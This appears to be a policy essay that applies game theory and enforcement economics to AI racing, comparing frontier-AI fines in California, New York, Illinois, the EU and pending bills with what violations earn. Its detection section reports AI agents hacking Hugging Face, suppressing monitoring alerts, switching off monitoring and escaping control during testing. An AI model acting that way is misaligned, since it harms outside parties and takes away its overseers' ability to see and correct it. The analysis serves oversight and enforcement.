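One of their examples shows why. The prize is 10,000 and takes 100 steps to reach, while the whole market is worth 4 in each round before then. A lone racer that moves 1.5 times as fast gets an average of 150 per round from the prize, barring disaster, and only 2.4 from the market, so a sanction that takes only the market income barely penalizes it. In very long races, detection becomes the main restraint on developers.

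*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) therefore studies sanctions that affect speed. A developer that restrains itself can slow down a rival that raced in the previous round, but doing so slows its own work too. In practice, the developer might report the rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse to share research with it. Competitors rather than courts impose these sanctions, which are closer to a partial stop order than to a fine.

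Suppose the sanction slows both developers equally. The racer keeps its lead and still wins, but it takes longer to collect the prize, so its average earnings per round fall. With a racer that moves 1.5 times as fast and a race of 100 steps, the model's formulas give the following results:

| Slowdown, as a share of the racer's speed | Chance of disaster above which restraint with sanctions is risk-dominant |
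|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Half | 67% |
| Three quarters | 56% |
| All of it | 33% |

In the last row, the sanction stops both developers, so neither reaches the prize. A developer that punishes a rival does terribly, but the sanction removes the whole dilemma zone, the range in which both would be better off restraining but racing spreads. Developers that restrain and are willing to sanction still do well against each other because they never have to punish, while a racer that meets one gets almost nothing. Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment encourages cooperation only if it hurts the offender much more than the punisher.

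They also examine rewards, in which a careful developer slows itself down to speed up another careful developer by sharing staff or knowledge. Rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the net gain is half a step per round, the threshold falls from 78 to 67 percent. Developers that give rewards remain rare, because a careful developer does better by accepting help without giving any. But the givers can displace racers, and careful developers that don't give rewards then displace the givers.

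### When penalties suppress development worth having

A sanction that slows the punisher only a little can deter too much racing. If it slows the racer from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5 and the punisher only from 1 to 0.7, the punisher overtakes the racer and wins the whole prize. Racing then becomes a losing choice however small the chance of disaster, even in the innovation zone, where both developers would be better off racing. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, a sanction that stops all racing lowers each developer's payoff by a sixth.

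Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer policy when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, because in their model rewards do not suppress useful risk-taking. Where the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products, they favour strong sanctions.

"Worth having" here refers only to the developers' own payoffs and ignores any harm to the public. Becker also counts an offender's gains as a benefit to society, but he subtracts them from the harm to everyone else. By that measure, some offences are worth permitting, but fewer than if only the offenders' gains counted.

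Over-regulation is not an inevitable result of compulsory penalties. Han and colleagues do not model a fine, but their payoffs make it possible to add one. A lone racer costs a restrained rival its half of the prize, or 1/2 in units of the prize spread over the rounds (B/W). Suppose the law makes every racer pay exactly that amount. With a racer 1.5 times as fast, the payoffs become:

| Chance of disaster | Racing against restraint, after the fine | Restraint against restraint | Racing against racing, after the fine | Restraint against racing | Dominant choice |
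|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | Racing |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0 | Racing |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0 | Restraint |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.125 | 0 | Restraint |

With the fine, the dominant choice changes at a 33 percent chance of disaster, which is also where mutual restraint becomes better for both developers than mutual racing. The two thresholds match because both comparisons depend on whether (1 − p)s is greater than 1, where p is the chance of disaster and s is the racer's speed. The developers still choose whether to race, but the fine makes each take account of the loss its racing causes a careful rival.

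The total fine equals B/(2s), or a third of the prize in this example. To set it, the regulator needs to know the prize's value and how much time racing saves, but not how likely a disaster is. The developers must judge that risk for themselves, and an overconfident developer would still race when it shouldn't. The calculation also assumes that every racer pays, even one that a disaster has ruined. If the authorities caught only one racer in ten, the fine would have to be more than three times the prize. It would have to be even larger to account for any harm to the public.

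### Promises that become punishable

Another way to avoid over-regulation is to punish only developers that break a promise to restrain themselves. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers that decide before a race whether to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a developer then breaks it, its partner or an outside institution imposes a sanction that slows it down. A developer that openly declines to commit may race without punishment.

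The model includes five kinds of developer:

- Some decline to commit and race.
- Some commit and then race anyway.
- Some never commit but always restrain themselves.
- Some commit and keep their word if the other developer commits too. Otherwise they race. They never punish anyone.
- Some do the same but also punish a partner that breaks its word.

Which kind of developer prevails depends on the chance of disaster. When it is low, most developers race and make no commitment, which is the better outcome for them. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that commit, keep their word and punish violations prevail. When the danger is higher, developers restrain themselves without any commitment. If sanctions instead apply to everyone who races, effective punishment that puts little burden on the punisher suppresses racing at low danger, and punishment that puts a heavy burden on them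 leaves too much racing in the dilemma zone.

Sanctions from an institution give similar results. A weaker sanction causes less over-regulation when it applies to everyone, but it also reduces racing less in the dilemma zone. When partners punish an offender and lose as much speed as the offender does, some developers make promises they intend to break.

The same idea lowers the penalty needed in the simple game. In an example with T = 8, only developers that break a mutual promise face a penalty, with an expected value of 2.25. If either developer declines to promise, both race without penalty and get 3 each.

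| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise | B declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 6, 6 | 0, 5.75 | 3, 3 |
| **A breaks its promise** | 5.75, 0 | 0.75, 0.75 | 3, 3 |
| **A declines** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to keep its promise, A does best by keeping its own. If A expects B to break it, A does best by declining to promise. Breaking a promise is never better than both keeping it and declining to make it, so each developer can reasonably rule it out. Each then loses nothing by promising and gains 3 if the other promises too. A penalty just above 2 is enough, compared with 3 for a rule that applies to everyone, because a developer that distrusts its rival can decline to promise instead of breaking the law by racing.

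Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry also depend on what others do, but a company that agrees to them and then races faces no penalty.

Han and colleagues note that the danger of a new technology often becomes clear only after people have adopted it widely, when it is harder to control. Under their scheme, the regulator does not need to estimate that danger in advance. Developers decide whether to commit, and they may decline because racing benefits them even though it endangers everyone else. The results also come from races between two developers. If a commitment among five takes effect only when all five agree, one developer that prefers to race can block it by declining, and nobody has the right to punish that developer.

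## Fines for frontier developers compared with what a violation earns

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) reproduces the penalty clause, under which a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" is liable in the same way as one that publishes no framework. A safety policy therefore gains some legal force once a developer writes it into its framework. The state can collect at most $1 million per violation.

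SB 53 lets developers revise a framework as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so a developer that regrets promising to pause can withdraw the promise instead of breaking it.

### Fines in force or already signed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its penalty clause, in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), covers much the same failures as California's. A large developer is liable if it doesn't publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report a safety incident or breaks its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states apply such fines only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align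 More Closely with California*.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the act's fines match New York's, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. The act also takes effect at the start of 2027, but developers don't have to hire outside auditors until 2028.

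Under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies whether it broke a duty under the Act, gave the Commission misleading information or refused access to a model. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

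Comparing these amounts with revenue requires using unaudited figures. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The table uses $70 billion.

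| Law | Enforceable from | Maximum fine | Time to take in that much at a $70 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 7.5 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | 7.5 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | 7.5 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | August 2026 | 3% of the preceding year's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days, if that turnover was also $70 billion |

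A developer would pay at most $3 million even if all three states fined it for the same first violation. A fixed fine takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A developer just over the $500 million threshold takes about 17.5 hours to bring in $1 million.

Lawyers have described these amounts in opposite ways. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* calls the Illinois fines "steep" and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the bill. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes in New York "modest", although the maximum fines are the same in both states.

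### Larger fines that lawmakers gave up

All of these state laws, or the bills that preceded them, once had higher penalties. California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. For violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation and up to $300 million for a later one.

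SB 53 began with a maximum fine of $10 million, which the California Legislature cut to $1 million before passing the bill. New York also lowered its fines. The first RAISE text set maximums of $10 million and $30 million, and the law firm Willkie (2025) noted that it also let the attorney general ask a court for an order against the developer. The New York Law Journal reports that the governor pressed for much lower penalties during negotiations, and an amendment reduced them to their present level.

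The first RAISE text also contained a duty that mattered more than the size of the fine. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that could create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The penalty clause that takes effect in 2027 lists no such duty. A developer that releases a dangerous model can still be liable in New York if the release violates its own framework, but the strictness of that rule depends on what the developer chose to write in the framework.

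### Fines that grow by the day

Most of the newer proposals would fine developers for each day a violation lasts. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would set the maximum at $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* puts the fine for a repeat violation at up to $90 million over 30 days. The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, even if it had nothing yet to sell.

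Several bills in Congress take the same approach. Senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September 2026 (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). It would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). The Frontier Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would allow up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Representative Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026).

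Two Senate bills set minimum fines instead of maximums. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to join a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced system. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the penalty as at least $1 million per day of violation. Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require companies to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. A company that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. PolicyRisk also describes an incident-reporting bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran that would cap fines at $2 million per violation, counting each day separately.

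| Proposal | Fine for one continuing violation | Share of daily revenue at a $70 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act 2.0, first violation | Up to $1 million a day | 0.5% |
| RAISE Act 2.0, later violations | Up to $3 million a day | 1.6% |
| Moran's reporting bill | Up to $2 million a day | 1.0% |
| Frontier Act | Up to $1 million a day | 0.5% |
| Schatz-Warner bill | Up to $250,000 a day | 0.13% |
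| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million a day | At least 0.5% |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | At least $100,000 a day | At least 0.05% |

None of these bills had become law by early October 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in September that the House had one week left to act before its recess for the midterm elections.

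### What a violation earns

A developer deciding whether to obey a law compares the expected penalty with the gain from violation, which is what it earns by breaking the rule instead of obeying it, before any penalty. This gain consists of the costs the developer saves plus the value of moving sooner. Revenue shows how easily a developer can pay a fine, but a developer with huge revenue might still gain almost nothing by breaking a minor rule, in which case a small fine is enough to deter it.

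No public data show what frontier developers would gain by breaking particular rules, so any estimate rests on assumptions. The gain also depends heavily on what the law requires, because publishing a document, delaying a release for tests and limiting training cost very different amounts.

If publishing a framework or a routine report costs $500,000 in staff time and legal advice, a $1 million fine deters a developer from skipping it when the chance of paying is above 50 percent. That chance should be high, since anyone can see that a required document is missing from a company's website. New York's current guidance calls for quarterly summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If each missing summary counted as a separate violation, a developer that filed none for a year could owe $10 million.

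The existing fines look large enough for simple paperwork. A separate New York penalty for not filing disclosures is much smaller, at $1,000 a day according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). That comes to $365,000 over a full year, which would not outweigh a saving of $500,000 but would outweigh the saving from skipping a filing that costs only a few thousand dollars to prepare.

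Reporting bad news can cost a developer far more than preparing the report. For example, a developer might be about to raise $10 billion when one of its models causes a serious safety incident. If the news would make investors pay 1 percent less, the developer gains $100 million by not reporting it. No fine under the three state laws for a single missing report comes close to that amount, and an incident is probably easier to hide than a missing framework. The duty to report incidents is therefore harder to enforce with a fine than the duty to publish a framework, although the maximum fine is the same for both.

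Suppose a developer with an annual revenue run rate of $70 billion releases a model a month before its tests would have finished. The early release raises that month's revenue by 2 percent, and serving customers costs half of the increase. The developer gains about $58 million, or 1 percent of a month's revenue.

A $1 million fine does not deter a developer from a gain this large, even if the developer is certain to pay it. California would have to find 59 separate violations, and New York 21, before the fines exceeded the gain. The $30 million maximum in the first RAISE text would also have been too small. A $90 million fine is enough only if the chance of paying it is above about 65 percent, because 65 percent of $90 million is $58.5 million.

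An early release might bring in much more or much less than this. Many new models only replace older ones, and a company that already has the best product may lose few customers by waiting. If the gain were a tenth as large, $5.8 million, the $90 million fine would deter a company that had a 6.5 percent chance of paying it, while the $1 million fine would not deter even a company certain to pay. But a month's lead with a much better model could bring in customers who stay for years, and the gain would include their later payments.

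None of the laws in the first table limits how much or how fast a developer may train, though a developer could break its own framework by continuing to train a model after promising to stop. From more training, it gains mostly a better position in the race, which may have little to do with this year's revenue.

Gan's model allows a rough estimate of this gain. In his baseline, a month's delay alone lowers a lab's expected value by 2.75 percent, so a lab that ignored a one-month halt while its rivals obeyed it would gain about that share, leaving aside the extra danger. For a company worth $500 billion, that is almost $14 billion. A $90 million fine that was certain to be imposed would outweigh the gain only for a company worth less than about $3.3 billion. In the version of the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, a month's advantage falls to about 0.57 percent,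 and that threshold rises to about $16 billion.

These values are rough estimates, but they suggest that a fine large enough to make companies file their reports could be thousands of times too small to make them stop training.

The next table shows how likely a developer must be to pay each fine for the expected fine to exceed the gain from the violation. It assumes the maximum EU fine and a developer with turnover of $70 billion in the preceding year.

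| Duty broken | Illustrative gain | $1 million fine | $90 million fine | $2.1 billion fine (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a routine document | $500,000 | 50% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Reporting an incident before a funding round | $100 million | Never enough | Never enough | 5% |
| Delaying a release by a month | $58 million | Never enough | 65% | 3% |
| Halting training for a month | $14 billion | Never enough | Never enough | Never enough |

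### When the gain also grows by the day

A daily fine solves the problem of scale if the gain from a violation is fixed, because the fine keeps rising until the developer obeys. A developer with a one-time gain of $58 million would owe more than that after 20 days at $3 million a day, or after 59 days at $1 million a day. Under the Schatz-Warner bill, the fine for a single violation would take 234 days to reach that amount.

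A developer that releases a model too early may profit from every day of the violation. Suppose the release adds 1 percent of daily revenue after costs, or $1.9 million a day. A fine of $3 million a day then deters the developer if the chance of paying is above 64 percent, whether the violation lasts a week or a year. A fine of $1 million a day never deters it, because the daily gain is larger than the fine.

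Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act's minimum fine of $1 million a day "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies". For a company with a $70 billion run rate, that fine exceeds the gain from a violation only if the gain, after costs, is less than about half a percent of revenue. A frontier developer's newest model could easily add more than that. The claim might still hold if the government regularly imposed several times the minimum, which the bill would allow.

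The Secure A.I. Development Act has a similar weakness, although its daily fine would continue for as long as the model was available. A developer that skipped the 21-day wait and raised its revenue by 1 percent over those three weeks would gain about $40 million. At the minimum of $100,000 a day, the fine would take 403 days to reach that amount, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

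The number of days may also be disputed. A developer that skips a month of tests and then completes them after release could claim that its violation lasted 30 days. The state might reply that the developer can't undo the release, so the violation continues until it withdraws the model. With a fixed gain of $58 million and a fine of $3 million a day, deterrence requires a 65 percent chance that the developer pays if the violation lasts 30 days, and a 32 percent chance if it lasts 60.

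Bills that set fines "per violation per day" also let a regulator count several violations at once. Under the Schatz-Warner bill, eight violations over 30 days could cost $60 million, slightly more than the gain from the early release. How a bill defines a violation can therefore matter as much as the dollar amount. A developer's lawyers would presumably argue that one release is one violation.

### What 3 percent of turnover comes to

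The EU's maximum fine is by far the largest in the first table, and it grows with the company. It is set at 3% of annual turnover, so a developer with steady revenue can't be fined more than 11 days' revenue for a single infringement. If the developer gains more than that from the infringement, the fine alone can't deter it.

For a developer that is growing quickly, it matters a great deal which year's turnover is used. Article 101 refers to the "preceding financial year" but does not specify what it precedes. EU competition law uses nearly the same phrase, which the EU's courts have generally taken to mean the year before the Commission's decision. If the courts read the AI Act the same way, a decision in 2026 would use turnover from 2025, even for a violation in 2026.

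Sherwood News reported in early 2026 that OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's annualized revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. If those were year-end figures and revenue grew steadily between them, OpenAI took in about $12 billion over 2025. Three percent of that is about $360 million, which a company with annualized revenue of $70 billion takes in in less than two days.

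A decision in 2027 would use the turnover of 2026, which will probably also be below $70 billion because the company began the year at a much lower run rate. If its run rate grew by a constant percentage each month from $20 billion in January to $70 billion at the end of September and then stayed there, its turnover for the year would be about $47 billion and the maximum fine about $1.4 billion.

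| Gain from violation | Decision in 2026 (maximum about $360 million) | Decision in 2027 (maximum about $1.4 billion) | After a full year at $70 billion (maximum $2.1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58 million | 16% | 4% | 3% |
| $1 billion | Never enough | 71% | 48% |

The fine again outweighs the gain when the chance of having to pay it is above the percentage shown. For the small gain, the EU's fine could deter a violation even if the Commission punished only one in six, and deterrence is easier if the decision comes later. The large gain assumes that releasing a month early raises that month's revenue by about a third and that the developer keeps half the increase after costs. A fine decided in 2026 could not deter a violation that earned this much. By 2027 the Commission could deter one, but only if it was likely to impose nearly the maximum fine.

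The actual fine may well be lower than the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. If it usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, offsetting the small gain would take a 41 percent chance of a sanction in 2027, and even a certain sanction would not offset the large gain.

Turnover can also be a poor guide to what a developer gains. Google sells far more advertising than AI, so if the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine could exceed anything its AI business earned from a violation. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing faces a maximum of €15 million, though it may have as much to gain from a lead as a company with large sales. RAISE Act 2.0 would reach such a laboratory through its spending.

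### Costs beyond the fine

The calculations so far count only the fine, but a sanctioned developer might lose much more. Customers could leave, injured people could sue, and investors could learn things the company had hoped to keep quiet. If so, a $1 million fine might deter violations mainly by making them public.

Suppose a developer gains $58 million from an early release and has a one-in-four chance of a $1 million fine. The violation becomes a losing choice if the sanction also costs the developer more than about $232 million in other ways. If half of revenue is profit, it would lose that much if customers worth $465 million in sales went elsewhere. That is less than two and a half days of revenue at a $70 billion annual run rate, so losing a small share of its business would be enough to make the violation unprofitable.

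Whether customers would leave is less certain. In a 2017 study of British financial companies, John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found that companies' market value fell by almost nine times the fine, on average, after regulators announced a sanction. But the loss beyond the fine occurred only when the misconduct had hurt people who dealt with the company, such as its customers and investors.

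The threat of losing customers does less to deter violations of laws against catastrophic risk, since the possible victims are mostly people who never bought anything from the developer. A company that skipped tests for whether its model could help make a biological weapon might have endangered the public while giving its customers a useful product a month early. Customers would have more reason to leave if the company had skipped tests of the security of their own data.

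Even with the ninefold loss added, a $1 million fine would total about $10 million, well below the $58 million gain. A $90 million fine would total about $900 million, so a 6.5 percent chance of a sanction would be enough to offset the gain. The ninefold figure is an average from British finance and may not hold for AI companies, and a shocking violation could cost a company far more than nine times a small fine.

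In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. WLRN describes the incident as a spur to new bills in Congress. Nobody fined OpenAI, but its revenue afterward gives some evidence of how customers reacted. Press reports put its annualized revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August and close to $70 billion in late September. The figures come from separate reports and may not measure the same thing. OpenAI also launched a new flagship model in between, so revenue might have risen even faster without the incident. Still, there is no sign of a loss large enough to make up for a fine being small.

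Lawsuits could cost a developer more than fines or lost sales, because damages depend on the harm. According to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A billion dollars is a thousand times the maximum fine. If a developer expected to pay for all the damage, a release that added a 6 percent chance of $1 billion in damage would cost it $60 million on average, enough to cancel the gain from releasing a month early. An added chance of 1 percent would cost it only $10 million on average.

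The state laws do little to make such lawsuits easier. New York's act doesn't give private people a right to sue over a violation, and it lets a developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. An injured person would have to rely on other law and show that the developer's conduct caused the injury, so a developer that skips its tests owes no compensation if nobody is harmed.

Some lawmakers want to increase this exposure. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an AI agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Murphy said company heads would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Law360's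 *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers.

The threat of prison could deter an executive from approving an early release even when a fine would not. The executive might receive a bonus if the release succeeds, and shareholders would pay any fine, but the executive would personally serve a prison sentence. Even a small chance of conviction could therefore outweigh a gain that goes mostly to other people. The Hawley-Murphy bill deals only with hacking, however, so an executive who approved a release without tests for biological risks would not face prison under it.

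The effect of a stock-market listing depends on who owns the developer. Google and Meta already have shareholders who can sell if a violation makes them doubt the management. A private developer has no daily share price to fall, although its next investors may offer less. Before it first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must disclose legal proceedings and risks that are important to buyers' decisions. A $1 million fine would barely affect the accounts of a company with $70 billion in revenue, but the conduct behind it might matter to buyers. If the company concealed that conduct, investors who later lost money could also sue over the concealment. Investors' reactions threaten a developer most in the months before a listing, when it also has the most to gain by hiding an incident.

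## Detection, delay and the ability to pay

Even a large fine can fail to deter a violation if the regulator never finds out, if the fine comes years after the gain, or if the company can't afford to pay it. Raising the maximum fine does not always solve these problems, and it can lead a regulator to inspect less.

### A game between regulator and developer

The calculations so far used a fixed chance of a sanction. In practice a regulator decides how often to inspect, and it has less reason to inspect when it expects developers to obey. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Melvin Dresher analysed an early version at RAND in 1962 for arms control.

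Suppose again that a developer can gain $58 million by releasing a model a month before its tests would have finished. The early release does $20 million of harm to the public unless the regulator inspects. An inspection costs $2 million, always finds the violation and comes in time to prevent the harm. The developer then keeps its gain but pays a fine of $116 million. The regulator counts the harm and the cost of inspecting, but not the money from fines. With the developer's payoff first, in millions of dollars, the game is:

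| | Regulator inspects | Regulator doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer violates** | −58, −2 | 58, −20 |

If the regulator always inspected, the developer would comply, and the regulator could then save $2 million by staying away. If the regulator never inspected, the developer would violate, and the regulator would want to inspect after all. The only equilibrium is one in which neither side can predict the other:

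1. The developer is willing to do either thing only if violating brings it nothing on average. If p is the chance of an inspection, this means 58 − 116p = 0, so the regulator inspects half the time.
2. The regulator is willing to do either thing only if staying away costs it as much as inspecting. If q is the chance of a violation, this means 20q = 2, so the developer violates 10 percent of the time.

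With many developers, the same equilibrium could mean that one in ten breaks the rule and the regulator checks half of all developers, without anyone having to choose at random.

The fine enters only the first calculation, so a larger fine changes how often the regulator inspects but not how often the developer violates:

| Fine | Chance of inspection | Chance of violation |
|---|---|---|
| $116 million | 50% | 10% |
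| $232 million | 25% | 10% |
| $580 million | 10% | 10% |

A higher fine would make the developer comply if inspections stayed as frequent. But the regulator would then find few violations, so it would inspect less often until violations became tempting again. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime and policing in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). The argument applies only to fines larger than the $58 million gain.

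Cheaper inspections do reduce violations. If an inspection cost $1 million instead of $2 million, the developer would violate only 5 percent of the time.

The result also depends on the regulator's motives and on whether it is free to stop inspecting. If it valued the $116 million fine as income, it would inspect whenever the chance of a violation exceeded about 1.5 percent, and a higher fine would lower that threshold. If a statute required it to inspect 51 percent of releases, the developer would always comply. With a fine of $580 million, inspecting 11 percent would be enough. A large fine can therefore save money on inspections if the regulator can't drop them once developers comply. Compulsory outside audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, meet this condition because they take place even when nobody suspects a violation.

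### What outsiders can find out

A regulator can learn a lot from mandatory reports without sending inspectors. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's deadline for most incidents is 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a news site about payments.

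Such reports make violations easier to find. If a journalist or a victim reveals an incident, the regulator only has to check whether the developer reported it. A developer that hides an incident commits a second offence by not reporting it.

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks, and those employees can sue over retaliation. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, companies must offer an anonymous way to report dangers. Once an employee shows a violation, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, and a court may make it pay the employee's legal fees. But "covered employees" are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer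 on another team who notices a skipped test gets less protection from this law.

Several weak sources of information can together deter a developer from releasing early. Suppose an audit has a 20 percent chance of revealing an early release, an incident report 20 percent and a whistleblower 30 percent. If the three are independent, the developer's chance of escaping all of them is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45 percent. The 55 percent chance of discovery makes a $116 million fine outweigh a $58 million gain, though none of the three would be enough alone. In practice, the three are unlikely to be independent, since a team that can keep a secret from its auditors can probably keep it from its colleagues too.

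Work that stays inside the company is the hardest to detect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals learn of a new capability only when a firm deploys it, and a regulator may not find out any sooner. No outside customers are there to notice a problem with a training run or with a model that the company uses only for its own research.

Sometimes the company itself doesn't know what its agents are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relates OpenAI's own account, in which the company learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also cites an October report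 by OpenAI that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

Whistleblowing and reporting duties both depend on someone first noticing a problem. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a developer concludes that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe it has, according to the National Law Review. A developer that watches its models less closely may therefore have fewer incidents to report. Auditors could reduce this problem by testing the developer's monitoring.

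SB 53 may not require developers to report some failures. According to the National Law Review's summary of the law, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it results in death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls can also count. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state. The law may not have required OpenAI to report most of these. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed such losses of control weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

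### A fine that arrives three years later

Suppose the regulator is certain to discover the early release and impose a fine of $90 million, but the developer pays it three years later. The developer receives the $58 million gain at once and can invest it until then. If its investments earn 10 percent a year, it needs $67.6 million today to have $90 million in three years, so breaking the law still loses money. At 20 percent a year it needs only $52.1 million, so breaking the law is profitable. The developer breaks even at a return of about 16 percent, and fast-growing companies often expect more than that.

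Three years would be quick for a large European case. The Commission opened formal proceedings against Google in November 2010 over its treatment of rival shopping services and fined it €2.42 billion in June 2017. Google appealed and gave a bank guarantee instead of paying while the case continued. The Court of Justice rejected its final appeal in September 2024, almost 14 years after the case began.

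| Developer's yearly return | Value today of $90 million due in three years | Value today if due after six years and seven months, as in the Google case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $78 million | $65 million |
| 10% | $68 million | $48 million |
| 20% | $52 million | $27 million |

Competition cases are unusually slow because the Commission has to define a market and show that the company abused its position in it. The Commission moved faster under the EU's Digital Services Act, taking about two years to fine the social network X in 2025. A case about a missing safety document might be quicker still, but one about whether a developer assessed its risks properly might take at least as long.

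If the gain comes only once, a larger fine can make up for the delay. At a 20 percent return, a fine of just over $100 million in three years cancels a gain of $58 million today. A delay could even raise the present value of the EU's maximum fine for a developer whose turnover grows faster than its investments.

Delay does more damage when an early lead becomes permanent. Suppose the release wins customers who bring in $58 million every year, starting now, and never leave. At a 20 percent return, this income is worth $348 million today, so a fine in three years would have to exceed $601 million to outweigh it. A regulator that acted within the first year and gave rivals a fair chance to win the customers back could limit the gain to the first $58 million. After three years, the developer has already collected payments worth $147 million in today's money, and the rivals may have left the market.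 Each year of delay therefore increases what the developer earns from the violation, whereas with a temporary lead it only adds interest to the fine required.

A race to build far more capable AI might end before the legal case does. The takeoff in Gan's baseline lasts 18 months, half the time the fine takes to arrive. It also has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, after which nobody would collect the fine, so a developer that believed those numbers would value a $90 million fine at $22.5 million before discounting it for the delay. The risk of ordinary business failure also makes the fine a weaker deterrent. If a developer earns 10 percent a year on its money and has a 30 percent chance of closing within three years, the fine is equivalent to a cost of about $47 million today, which is less than the gain.

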